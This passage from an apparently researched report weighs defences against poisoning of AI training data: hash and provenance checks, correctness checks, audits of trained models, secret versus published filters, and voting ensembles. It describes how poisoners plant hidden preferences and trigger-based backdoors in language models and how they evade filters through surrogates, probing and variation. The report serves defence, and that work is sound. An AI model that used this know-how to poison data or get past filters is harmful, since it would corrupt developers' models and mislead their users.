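In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, word-frequency filters and language-model judges failed to recognise the poison, removing at most 5.8% of the items. This result is narrower than their claim that even someone who knows exactly how the poison was added cannot filter it out, and it doesn't show that the preference would survive the removal of most of the poison. In the main experiments every item was poisoned, so a perfect filter would have left nothing to train on, and the useful decision for the company was whether to accept the data set at all.

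The classifier's results also show that single items carry some evidence of poisoning. It sorted items into five classes, clean or one of the four targets, and was right 40% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. The poisoned answers therefore differ slightly from clean ones, so Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that no filter can separate poison from identical natural data doesn't settle the matter here. A developer who used such weak evidence to delete items one by one would delete many good ones. But averaging the evidence over thousands of items from one supplier could identify a poisoned data set with near certainty, provided the developer already had similar poison to train the classifier on.

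### From fine-tuning to pretraining

All these experiments poisoned fine-tuning data. Web poisoners mostly target pretraining, the first and much longer stage of training, and the results may not carry over to it.

The main obstacle is the amount of poison needed. A poisoner would have to add 2.1 billion documents to make up 40% of a web mix like Olmo 3's, which has 3.15 billion. A much smaller share might have some effect, but clean data dilutes the attack, so the effect would probably be slight. Later training could remove it, as instruction tuning removed most of the planted brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' study.

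Such poison may also have less effect if it appears early in pretraining. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned students on number lists, starting from copies of models saved at different points in pretraining. The lists had little effect on early copies and a much larger effect on late ones. The researchers never mixed poison into pretraining data, so this evidence is indirect.

This kind of attack is more plausible when a developer has a language model rewrite its whole corpus. If that model had a hidden preference, its wording would be on every page, and the attacker wouldn't need to supply a large share of the corpus. None of these studies tested that case.

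### Where the data came from

Some checks don't depend on how an item reads. The simplest is an integrity check, which tests whether an item has changed since it was first collected. Carlini and colleagues recommended such checks in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2024), the source of the $60 estimate for expired web domains. If a data set is a list of links to images, its maker can publish a hash of each image, a short string computed from the file that changes whenever the file does, so that people who download the images later can detect swapped files.

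Comparing hashes takes almost no computing time, but it discards usable data, since a picture that a website has merely resized will no longer match. Attackers can't fake a match, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash under a modern hash function. But a match shows only that the file is unchanged, so the check will miss poison that was already there when the maker compiled the list. It will also miss a Phantom Transfer data set downloaded exactly as its author published it.

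Provenance records help with that case because they let a developer judge a supplier's items together. A company that buys answers from 20 suppliers could train one model on everything and 20 more that each leave out one supplier, then compare the models' responses. Draganov and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on open models took about an hour each on one high-end graphics processor, so training all 21 models would take about 21 hours of processor time. The comparison would find only the preferences that the company tested for. Draganov and colleagues recommend provenance checks but did not test any.

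To pass a filter that judges documents by their source, an attacker needs a source with a good reputation. The attacker can buy an expired domain, which comes with its history, or post a comment on a respected website, where it appears under that site's name. Spam filters that judge senders by reputation have the same weakness. Provenance is hardest to use on open web crawls, where the developer usually knows little more than an address and a date.

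### Public disclosures

People who run poisoning tools sometimes disclose the tools' web addresses. The eight addresses that Zhang and colleagues searched for in Common Crawl came from such disclosures on Reddit. A developer can block an address in seconds, even if its pages are fluent.

A blocklist of those eight would have missed most of the material, though. Zhang and colleagues also looked up two websites that no post in their collection had disclosed, both run by the developer of the tarpit Iocaine. Common Crawl held 4,353 different generated documents from these two sites, or 88.5% of all the tool output the team found.

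A poisoner can avoid such a blocklist just by not publicizing the attack, and one who works alone has no reason to publicize it. Some poisoners want publicity because they need volunteers. Poison Fountain's developer, for example, published instructions for website owners who wished to take part, and blocking the developer's own address doesn't stop the poison that the volunteers' sites serve.

### Checking whether the content is right

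Correctness checks directly address the weakness of quality filters, but some are much harder than others. Looking up whether a function exists is easy, but it identifies poison no better than looking up libraries does. Among Python files that use the standard library, Zhang and colleagues found a nonexistent name in 3.4% of those from Poison Fountain and 3.8% of genuine ones.

Having a language model look for errors costs more. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as their human reviewers and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.92, while the models' agreement with the reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. Yet GPT-5.4-mini judged 64.6% of the documents defective, close to the human figure of 68.0%, because it wrongly flagged almost as many documents as it missed. A model like this could help a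 developer decide whether to trust a source, even though it is a poor guide to which documents to delete. The models did worst on broken logic and misused functions, which a reader can often find only by following the whole document.

Running the code would expose many of those errors. A test that saved a value and read it back would catch the Poison Fountain program that stored empty values. To pass such tests, a poisoner would have to supply working code, which defeats the purpose of a service meant to spread broken code. Testing is less effective against backdoors, because code that misbehaves only in rare circumstances can pass ordinary tests. The developer also needs a test for each program, the other software it depends on, and an isolated computer to run it safely. Many files in a crawl are fragments that can't run. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking how programs behave, but they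 didn't measure how much poison this would catch.

For factual text, a developer can compare claims with a knowledge graph, a database of statements such as "this drug treats that disease". In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues used a medical knowledge graph to screen a trained model's answers, so their results don't measure how well the method would clean a training set. Experts have to build and update the graph, and the check can't distinguish a false claim from a true discovery that the graph lacks. A poisoner can avoid the check by choosing subjects that no graph covers, such as which of two companies makes better products.

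None of these checks would stop Phantom Transfer. Its answers can be entirely correct, and Madrid is the capital of Spain.

### Examining the trained model

An audit after training tests the model for the behaviour the poison was meant to produce, so it no longer matters what the poisoned data looks like. But the developer has to pay for training before learning whether the data was safe, and may have to train again.

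Draganov and colleagues tried several audits on models poisoned to favour Reagan. In one, an automated tool called Petri held long conversations with each model and rated how much attention its behaviour deserved. With the standard settings, the poisoned models scored 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10 and a clean model scored 6.4, so the scores hardly separated them.

Asking plain questions worked better. The researchers asked each model what it liked and where its loyalties lay, and GPT-5 judged the replies. It flagged the poisoned models every time, but it also flagged the clean model 30% of the time. If five models in a hundred were poisoned, an audit with these error rates would flag all five and about 28 of the 95 clean ones. For two of the four students, GPT-5's explanations never mentioned Reagan, so it may have been reacting to something else.

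Attackers can make such questions much less useful by adding a condition. Draganov and colleagues built a version in which models favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan. Half of its 50,000 items were poisoned, and the preference survived both paraphrasing and the judge that knew the method. Direct questions raised suspicion in 0% to 20% of audits for three of the students and 80% for the fourth, compared with 10% for a clean model, but never revealed the backdoor. The condition limited the attacker's choices, since the reverse, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target, worked much less well.

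Other methods examine the model's parameters, so they don't depend on finding the right question. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compares the change in a student's parameters with directions that the original model associates with particular words, to identify a trait the student has picked up. The developer needs the model from before and after fine-tuning, but not the training data. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes a method that measures how far the student has moved towards a trait during training and uses that measurement to limit that movement. The developer has to know which trait to watch for.

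Both methods were designed for subliminal learning, where a single direction inside the network seems to account for most of the effect. Steering vectors reproduced Phantom Transfer poorly, so it may work differently, and a tool that searches for one direction could miss it.

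## Publishing a filter or keeping it secret

If a developer publishes its filter, researchers can check how it works, but poisoners can also run it on their own computers and rewrite their pages until the pages pass. Secrecy makes both harder. Cipher designers have faced a similar choice since the 19th century and mostly favour openness, but part of their reasoning depends on a feature of ciphers that filters lack.

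### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that it should cause no trouble if an enemy steals the system. The key, a short secret value that the users can change whenever they like, keeps the messages safe. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the principle as "The enemy knows the system being used."

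Designers who follow the principle assume that the enemy knows the design, but they don't have to publish it. A developer could test a filter against attackers who have the complete code and then keep the code private. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack. They object to relying mainly on secrecy because it creates a false sense of security and because secretive developers hear less from outsiders who might have found their mistakes.

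*Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre CITP, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. People can use different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited damage, whereas a design is hard to vary. Designers can also calculate how long an enemy would need to guess a random key. A key of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Nobody can similarly calculate how long a poisoner would need to guess a filter's design, such as the fact that it counts full stops.

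*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* applies the principle to machine learning and sets two conditions for a legitimate secret: the defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers newly drawn for each decision can meet both conditions. A fixed random number added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

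### Could part of a filter serve as a key?

A learned filter has three parts that a developer might keep secret while publishing the rest.

| Part | How easily the developer can replace it | How a poisoner can manage without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | At once, though a large change costs good data or lets in bad data | Write pages that would pass any plausible threshold |
| Weights | Within days, but retraining on the same examples gives similar decisions | Train a surrogate on similar examples |
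| Training data | Slowly, if experts have to label new examples | Collect similar examples from public sources |

The threshold is the easiest part to change, but a poisoner doesn't have to know it exactly. A cautious guess is enough, unlike with a cryptographic key, where one wrong digit makes the guess useless. Suppose a filter removes pages with a suspicion score above some secret value between 0.3 and 0.7. A poisoner who keeps every page below 0.3 gets them all through, wherever the threshold is. But a page that scores 0.29 may do less harm than one that scores 0.69, so secrecy can still limit the damage.

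Developers also have little freedom to choose a threshold that poisoners won't expect. *DataComp-LM* found that keeping the top 10% of documents gave the best models, so a poisoner who has read it can make a good guess at the threshold another developer will use with the same kind of classifier.

Replacing a filter's weights takes little computation compared with training a language model. O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors for a complete run of their filter against biological-weapons knowledge, which was less than 1% of the computation they used for training. Getting a new filter that makes different mistakes is harder, because two classifiers trained on the same examples may have quite different weights and still accept nearly all the same pages.

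New training examples would change the filter's decisions more, but they take more work to produce. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 documents, some of them labelled by experts. So none of the three parts is much like a cryptographic key. The closest equivalent is a random choice that the developer makes again for each run.

### The argument for secrecy

The case for hiding a filter is that attackers adapt to what they can observe. Poisoners of pretraining data get slow and weak feedback, so if they can't see the filter, they have little to adapt to. Secrecy should therefore force them to write more pages for the same effect, or to write weaker ones.

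The experiments on crawler tarpits show how much knowing one rule can help a poisoner. At the survival rates Zhang and colleagues measured with and without full stops, a poisoner who knew FineWeb's punctuation rule would need about 272 pages to get 250 through, and one who broke it unknowingly would need about 1,520. But most people end their paragraphs with full stops anyway, so most poisoners would satisfy the rule without having read it.

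Known poisoners have also made little use of public filters. Poison Fountain's developer, for example, doesn't seem to have tuned its output to pass even FineWeb's. A defender of secrecy can reply that this poisoner wants to harm AI models in general and doesn't depend on getting through any one pipeline. A company paying to make models favor its product would have more reason to test its pages against public filters first.

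Older evidence supports the claim about feedback. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, measured how many queries an attacker needs to get past a filter without seeing inside it. They trained two common kinds of linear spam filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages. They then simulated a spammer trying to disguise one spam message by changing as few words as possible. The spammer could send any message to a test account and see whether the filter blocked it.

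The spammer starts with a legitimate message that the filter accepts and lists the words in which it differs from the ideal spam. The spammer then removes these differences one at a time, restoring any whose removal makes the filter block the message. When the spammer can't remove any single difference, they try to replace two differences with one new one. Lowd and Meek proved that when neither step works any longer, the message has at most twice the minimum number of differences needed to pass the filter.

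| Words the spammer could change | Filter | Median words changed | Median test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

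In more than half the runs, the disguise took at most 17% more changes than the minimum needed, and it never took more than 50% above that minimum. These figures exclude the runs in which the method failed to get started, which were 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. The spammer never learned the filter's weights and only had to guess that its features were English words. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the approach to a wider class of filters, again without reconstructing the boundary between accepted and rejected items.

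An attacker can feasibly send 9,000 test messages to an email account, but a web poisoner sees the result of a test only when a developer releases a data set or a model. If that happened twice a year, running 9,000 tests one after another would take 4,500 years. With a published classifier, they would take minutes. This fits the view, which Princeton CITP attributes to the law professor Peter Swire, that secrecy does little against attackers who can easily probe a system but makes more sense when probing is difficult or impossible.

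A poisoner can, however, test many pages at once. Finding a threshold between 0 and 1 to the nearest thousandth takes about ten rounds if the poisoner tests one page at a time and uses each result to choose the next page's score. It takes one round if the poisoner posts 999 pages with evenly spaced scores and later checks which ones survived. Slow feedback therefore hurts a poisoner who needs many rounds much more than one who can post many variants at once.

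A poisoner can easily check which pages survived the filter if the developer releases the data. If the developer releases only a model, the poisoner has to infer which pages survived from how the model behaves. The secret sequences that Bouaziz and colleagues planted show that a model's behavior can reveal something about its training data. But a quality filter would probably have removed those sequences, and a poisoner can't use a removed marker to learn whether other pages survived. Keeping the filter secret therefore works much better when the data is secret too.

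Secrecy can also fail all at once. *The Non-Security of Secrecy* points out that a lost secret can't be recovered. An employee might copy a filter's code to a new employer, and the developer might never find out. The timing of pretraining makes this problem less serious, because a poisoner has to post pages before the crawler arrives, while the developer can choose or change the filter after the crawl is complete. So a leak of last year's filter helps the poisoner only if this year's is similar.

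### The argument for publication

Advocates of publication reply that poisoners don't need access to the filter because they can guess or approximate it. They add that outside testing finds failures the developer missed, and that other people can reproduce and audit the data only if they know how the developer made it.

Researchers have often defeated hidden classifiers by attacking a surrogate model that approximates them. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) reports that attackers using surrogates easily circumvented defences that hid a model's gradients. For web text, Graf and colleagues assume that a poisoner can run released filtering tools, which are reasonable surrogates for a private pipeline built from similar parts.

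The transfer experiments in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* test what happens when an attacker is wrong about how the defender trains its model. Koh and colleagues prepared poison for the Enron emails as before, assuming a particular way of training the spam classifier, but the defender trained it differently.

In one test, the attackers assumed that the defender would use a strength of 0.09 for regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. When the defender used 0.009 instead, the influence attack produced less than 10% error under the L2 filter, which removes emails far from their class average, but the min-max attack still produced 22%. Stronger regularisation generally made the attacks more damaging under this filter, because it left the model less able to fit both the poison and the clean emails.

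In one other test, the defender stopped training after a single pass through the data. In another, the defender used a different loss function from the one the attackers expected. All three attacks still worked against four of the five filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage from all three.

This result arose because the loss filter scores each email with a trained model, and the attackers had predicted the wrong model. The L2 filter uses distances from a class average, which don't depend on how the defender trains the classifier, so the attackers could still predict which emails would pass it. Koh and colleagues conclude that attackers should leave a larger safety margin against filters like the loss filter. The min-max attack already left a larger margin than the others, and at first it became more effective under the loss filter when the defender strengthened regularisation.

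These results give only limited support for secrecy. The attackers knew the clean emails and had designed their poison to pass all five filters, so hiding which one was in use would have gained the defender little. They didn't know the training method, but keeping that secret wouldn't protect most quality filters for web text in the same way, because those filters don't score pages with the language model that the developer is about to train. The experiment does suggest that a developer with a loss-based filter has good reason to hide its training method.

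Publishing a filter lets outsiders look for its flaws. Hall and colleagues argue that security flaws exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and the same applies to flaws in filters. Tramèr and colleagues showed that designers are poor at finding flaws in their own designs. Zhang and colleagues could trace FineWeb's success against Poison Fountain to one rule about letters only because the pipeline was public. A developer who learns that a filter relies almost entirely on one crude rule knows what to fix.

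Poisoners can also read published findings about a filter's weaknesses, and a filter is harder to repair than software. A software company can send its users a patch, but repairing a filter doesn't fix the models that the developer and others have already trained on the old data. Security researchers deal with a milder form of this problem through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay. For a filter, the delay would have to be long enough to filter the data again and perhaps retrain a model.

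A developer could also keep the filter secret and pay outside experts to attack it. They might find most of the flaws the public would, but readers would have to trust the developer's account of the results. Publishing a filter doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the faults promptly.

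Researchers who have the filter and the raw pages can rebuild a data set, change one rule and see which pages enter or leave. They can also search the result for poison that the developer missed. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models so that others could study the effects of removing particular data. Publishing a filter like theirs doesn't always help an attacker, because someone who tampers with a finished model can't change what the filter removed before training.

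A developer who publishes the data for auditing but hides the filter still reveals much of the filter. According to Graf and colleagues, all of FineWeb and DCLM, and 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the Olmo team's data set, come from Common Crawl. Anyone can download the same crawl and compare it with the published data to mark each page as kept or removed.

That comparison gives an attacker far more labeled examples than patiently querying the filter could. In Zhang and colleagues' test, FineWeb's filters kept 8.7% of raw pages. At that rate, a million raw pages would supply about 87,000 accepted examples and 913,000 rejected ones, enough to train a surrogate. Some labels would be wrong, because a developer may drop a page as a duplicate or leave it out of a random sample. The labels also wouldn't show which rule removed a page, but a poisoner who only wants to pass the filter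 doesn't need to know that.

A developer who wants its filter to stay secret therefore has to hide the data too and give up public auditing. It could still let selected auditors see the filter and the data under a confidentiality agreement. This would allow outside checks without revealing the filter to poisoners, though far fewer people would be looking.

### Hiding a rule from the people it judges

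In the arguments so far, everyone who adapts to a filter is an attacker. Research on strategic classification covers a more mixed population. For example, some loan applicants who adjust their finances to meet a bank's criteria deserve the loan. In the standard model, which Hardt and colleagues set out in 2016, the bank chooses a rule by anticipating how applicants will respond and then announces it, and applicants change their details if the gain is worth the cost. Hardt and colleagues rejected secrecy as a solution because details of a rule leak out and outsiders can learn the rule from the decisions it produces.

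In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when the bank hides such a rule. Suppose applicants with a score of 50 or more will repay, and any applicant can raise their score by up to 10 points without becoming more likely to repay. A bank that publishes its rule sets the passing score at 60. Everyone from 50 to 59 raises their score to 60 and gets the loan, while nobody below 50 can reach 60, so the bank makes no mistakes.

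Now the bank hides the bar, and applicants believe it is 58. Those with scores from 50 to 57 raise them to 58, and those at 58 or 59 do nothing. Because of this two-point error, the bank refuses everyone who started between 50 and 59, although all of them would have repaid. If applicants had believed the bar was 62, only those at 50 and 51 would have given up and lost their loans.

Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting change the price of opacity:

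price of opacity = error rate when applicants have to guess the rule − error rate when they know it

They proved that hiding the rule raises the error rate whenever it changes the outcome for a share of applicants more than twice the error rate under the open rule. Each changed outcome either adds a mistake or corrects one, and secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the open rule made. If secrecy changes 10% of outcomes and the open rule was wrong for 3% of applicants, it corrects mistakes for at most 3% and adds them for at least 7%, so the error rate rises by at least four percentage points.

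They also tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a lending website. Applicants learned about the hidden rule from examples of other people's results. With few examples, secrecy raised the error rate by about nine percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, secrecy still raised it by about four points. But secrecy can also help. In a simulated population drawn from two overlapping bell curves, the hidden rule made fewer mistakes than the open one.

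Whether secrecy hurts a data developer depends on who adapts to the filter. In Ghalme and colleagues' model, a bank's secrecy changes outcomes only by turning approvals into refusals. This hurts the bank because many of those refused are good applicants who guessed the rule wrong. Most people who write web pages have never heard of training-data filters and don't write to satisfy them, so hiding the filter doesn't affect whether their pages pass. If nearly everyone who adapts is a poisoner, nearly every wrong guess removes poison, and the price of opacity is negative, meaning that secrecy helps the developer.

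The result would be different for a company that buys data, because honest suppliers who don't know the filter's rules may format or shorten good material in ways that get it rejected. A buyer with many honest suppliers and few poisoners could lose more from secrecy than it gains.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) identifies another way for secrecy to backfire. In its model, people arrive one at a time and know only past rules, so they respond to a weighted average of those rules. The decision-maker updates the rule as it learns which decisions were wrong. Poisoners who study old versions of a filter are in a similar position to the people in the model.

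If the rule is public, people who can't pass have no reason to change their details, so the decision-maker sees their real ones. These people may change their details if the rule is hidden, because they still hope to pass. The decision-maker then sees false details that several kinds of person could have adopted, and learns less from each mistake. In the worst case, this multiplies the number of mistakes by the number of kinds of person who can adopt the same false details. In other cases the factor is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight people give each past rule relative to the next more recent one. If γ is 0.9, the factor is about ten.

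These are worst-case results for decision-makers who don't randomise. They assume that at least one of the rules under consideration would make no mistakes, and that the decision-maker finds out after every decision whether it was right. A developer of a language model rarely learns that a page it kept was poison, so it has less to learn from whether or not its filter is secret. The problem is more relevant to a developer who retrains a filter on the poison it catches. If poisoners are aiming at an old filter, the caught pages show how they try to evade that filter and may be a poor guide to how they would evade the current one.

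### What developers publish now

The builders of FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma 3 publish enough detail for outsiders to rebuild their filters. Graf and colleagues could run the Dolma 3 steps on their own pages, including the checks for an English score above 0.65 and at least two common English words such as "the", and the separate quality threshold for each topic. They have also published the code for HalfLife, which a poisoner can use to estimate how many injected comments would survive.

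Commercial developers are less open. Hall and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that companies had generally preferred to hide how they collect data and train models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A poisoner can use a list of sources to choose where to place text, but can't learn from it the weights or thresholds that determine which pages pass the filter.

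The evidence for either policy is indirect. Koh and colleagues hid the training method from their attackers, while Lowd and Meek let theirs query a fixed filter without limit. Graf and colleagues tested only public filters. In a direct comparison, two groups of attackers would face the same filter with the same task, but only one group could read the code. Researchers would measure how much poison survives and how much harm it does after training. They would also have to vary how often the group without the code gets feedback, because a secret filter offers much less protection when attackers can query it every day than when they can query it twice a year.

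## Combining several filters

A developer who can't keep a filter secret can still use several, so that poison has to get past all of them. Researchers call any such combination an ensemble, but ensembles protect in very different ways. A developer can require every item to pass every filter. It can let the filters vote and remove only the items most of them flag. Or it can divide the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and let the models vote on every answer. Only divided training comes with a guarantee against an attacker who knows everything about the defence, but it is expensive.

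### Passing every filter

Suppose a developer has three filters, each of which misses 10% of poison and removes 5% of genuine items. If the filters make their mistakes independently, a poisoned item gets past all three with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. A genuine item gets past all three with probability 0.95³, or about 86%, so the developer loses about 14% of its genuine data.

| Rule for keeping an item | Ordinary poison kept | Genuine items removed | Poison kept if designed to pass all three |
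|---|---|---|---|
| Passes one filter | 10% | 5% | 100% |
| Passes all three | 0.1% | 14.3% | 100% |
| Passes at least two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% | 100% |

The majority vote in the last row makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single filter, because it errs only when at least two filters are wrong about the same item. But it makes an adaptive attack easier, since the poisoner can ignore one of the three filters.

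All the figures for ordinary poison assume that the filters' errors are independent. If 8% of the poison is fluent enough to pass any quality filter, a hundred such filters will still keep that 8%. The comparison with one filter also unfairly favors the combination, because the three filters together discard nearly three times as much genuine data. To limit the total loss to 5%, each filter could remove only about 1.7% of genuine items, and at that looser setting each would miss more poison.

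An extra filter hinders a poisoner who knows the filters only if it blocks the most harmful items that the other filters would let through. It can catch a lot of ordinary poison and still miss those items.

### What each of five filters contributed

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh and colleagues designed their poison to evade five filters at once, then ran each filter separately. They didn't test a chain of all five. A chain would probably have removed little more of the poison, since the same items were designed to pass every filter. But because each filter removed 5% of the data, a chain could have removed up to 23%.

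Koh and colleagues also worked out how much each filter limited the attacker. The L2 filter was essential, because without a limit on distance an attacker can change the model arbitrarily. The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points on every data set and mattered most on the image data sets. With 1% poison and no slab filter, the influence attack raised the error to 4% on MNIST-1-7 and 8% on Dogfish. With the slab filter, the attack had almost no effect on MNIST-1-7 and raised the error to 5% on Dogfish.

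The loss filter lowered the error on the Enron emails by a few points. This was partly accidental, because rounding a word count of 0.01 up to 1 can make a poisoned email fit the model much worse. The k-NN and SVD filters gave almost no extra protection against clustered poison.

That ranking applies to an attacker who knows about clustering. A developer might still keep an SVD filter to stop careless poisoners who spread their items out, but shouldn't count it as another obstacle for careful ones.

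### Combined defences for finished models

Researchers had already tried combining weak defences against adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked several such combinations with full knowledge of how they worked. One combination ran three unrelated detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The attackers searched for altered images that kept the highest of the three detectors' suspicion scores low.

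On CIFAR-10, the alteration needed to fool the classifier, measured as the total change to the pixels, rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, but people still couldn't see it. Another defence combined classifiers that specialised in different groups of digits. Fooling it took 81% more alteration than fooling an ordinary classifier, but the attack succeeded on every image tested.

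The detectors also had overlapping weaknesses. Two were classifiers trained to recognise altered images, one from the pixels and the other from the network's inner layers. Images designed to fool one of these classifiers also fooled the other 43% to 51% of the time. The third detector measured how unusual an image's representation was, and images designed to fool it fooled the two classifiers only about 20% of the time. Detectors that work differently may therefore overlap less, but the third detector was weak. More than 90% of the images designed to fool either classifier fooled it too.

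These attackers had an easier task than a poisoner because they only needed to change one answer from a finished model. Poisoned data has to pass the filters and still affect training. Each extra filter may therefore hinder a poisoner more than these figures suggest.

### Combined filters for training data

TraceGuard, the filter for images paired with text, turns six measurements into five rankings of the whole data set and counts how many rankings place an item near the top. Li and colleagues chose this over averaging the measurements because an item that is extreme on only one of them can still have an ordinary average. The rankings share some measurements, so agreement among all five is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent filters would be.

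After TraceGuard filtered the data, the attack success rate was at most 1% in 13 of 19 set-ups. But it also removed items from data sets that contained no poison, and combining six measurements didn't stop attackers who varied the images and the wording together.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, combine checks differently to protect models that summarise documents. They first select the training examples with the most influence on the model, then look among those for signs of poisoning, such as reversed sentiment or invented facts. Requiring both avoids flagging genuine examples that are merely influential. The developer then trains the model further to undo the effect of the flagged examples.

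This repair restored 85.3% of the model's original behaviour after standard attacks and 78% to 82% after adaptive ones. A separate test, which needs only the finished model, measures how strongly the model reacts to small changes to a document that preserve its meaning. It detected 95% to 98% of models poisoned by adaptive attacks. Thota and Nilizadeh designed the two defences for different situations and advise using one or the other, though the two might work well together because they use different evidence.

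Some evidence supports combining defences at different stages, although it concerns documents that a model looks up while answering a question. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) describes a filter that removes suspicious documents before a second defence combines information from the rest. Together they cut the average attack success rate to 1.22%, lower than either achieved alone.

### Voting by slices of time

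The filters in a vote can all use the same method but learn what is normal from different data. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues used this idea in *Casting out Demons* (2008) to clean the training data for programs that detect attacks on web servers. They assumed that any particular attack appears only briefly, so most periods are free of it.

The researchers recorded about 500 hours of traffic to three servers and divided the first 300 hours into three-hour slices. They trained a small anomaly detector, which they called a micro-model, on each slice. The 100 micro-models classified every packet in the next 100 hours. The researchers removed a packet if the share of micro-models that flagged it as abnormal exceeded a threshold *V*. They trained the final detector on the remaining packets and tested it on another 100 hours.

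Suppose *V* is 0.35 and all votes count equally. An attack that appeared in 20 of the 100 slices may look normal to those 20 micro-models, but the other 80 flag it, and 0.80 is well above the threshold. An attack that appeared in 70 slices gets only 30 votes against it and stays in the training data. In general, the method works if

share of micro-models that learned the attack as normal < 1 − *V*

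so here an attacker has to poison at least 65 slices. A lower threshold would force the attacker to poison more, but it would also remove more unusual genuine traffic.

Cleaning the traffic worked well when the assumption about time held. One detector, Anagram, caught none of the attacks when trained on the uncleaned traffic, because that traffic contained the same attacks. When trained on the cleaned traffic, it caught all of them on all three servers and raised false alarms on at most 0.34% of packets.

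Cretu and colleagues then put one attack packet into every slice and into the traffic used for the final detector. Detection fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. An attacker can therefore defeat the vote by being persistent, without making the attack look like genuine traffic.

To be learned as normal, the attack also has to look similar in every slice. In another test, the researchers used a program that rewrites malicious code to produce 2,100 different versions, and put 20 into each slice. The micro-models still flagged all 100 versions in the traffic they classified, because on average 82% of the short byte sequences in each version were unfamiliar. The variation would defeat a search for duplicates, but it also kept the micro-models from learning the attack as normal.

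To counter persistent attacks, Cretu and colleagues had the servers share descriptions of the traffic they had found abnormal. If an attacker had poisoned only one server's data, that server could clean it using the other two servers' descriptions. This brought detection back to 100%. To evade this defense, the attacker would have to poison all the servers over the same period. But a dishonest participant could describe genuine traffic as abnormal, a problem the researchers left for later work.

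Slicing the data by time would probably protect a web crawl less well, because a poisoner can put up a page and leave it there, and each new crawl may save it again. Slicing by website or supplier instead would force the poisoner to control many sources, which is usually harder than waiting.

### Training on separate parts of the data

Cretu and colleagues used votes to choose the data for one final model. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, don't remove any data or train a final model. They let the models trained on separate parts answer every question by vote, in these steps:

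1. Compute a hash of each training item as a number. Divide it by the number of parts, *k*, and use the remainder to choose the item's part.
2. Train one model on each part. Fix the order of the items and the random numbers used in training, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Give each new input to all *k* models and return the answer with the most votes.

An item's hash must not depend on the other items. If the developer assigned items to parts in turn, inserting one at the beginning would move all the later items to different parts and could change every model. With a hash, an inserted item changes only the part it joins, and so at most one vote.

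Suppose 11 models judge an email, and eight vote "spam" while three vote "genuine". A poisoner wants it to pass as genuine.

| Models the poisoner controls | Votes for "spam" | Votes for "genuine" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | Spam |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | Spam |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | Spam |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | Genuine |

Each changed vote narrows the gap by two, so the number of inserted or deleted items that can't change the answer is

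certificate = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

Here that is 5 / 2, rounded down to 2. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the developer first subtracts one from the gap. Editing an existing item counts as two changes, because it removes one item and adds another, possibly in a different part.

The proof makes no assumption about what poison looks like, and it already assumes that the attacker fully controls any model whose part contains even one poisoned item. An attacker who knows the hash can adjust each item until it lands in a chosen part. The best use of that knowledge is to put each item in a different part whose model votes "spam", which still takes three items. Knowing the training method, the clean data or the test email can't reduce that number either, so the guarantee holds even if everything is published.

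*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificate also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data. Models trained on parts of the data that contain no poison never learn to respond to the trigger, so they outvote the others if there are enough of them. Steinhardt and colleagues' limit on average loss can't give this protection.

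### What the guarantee costs

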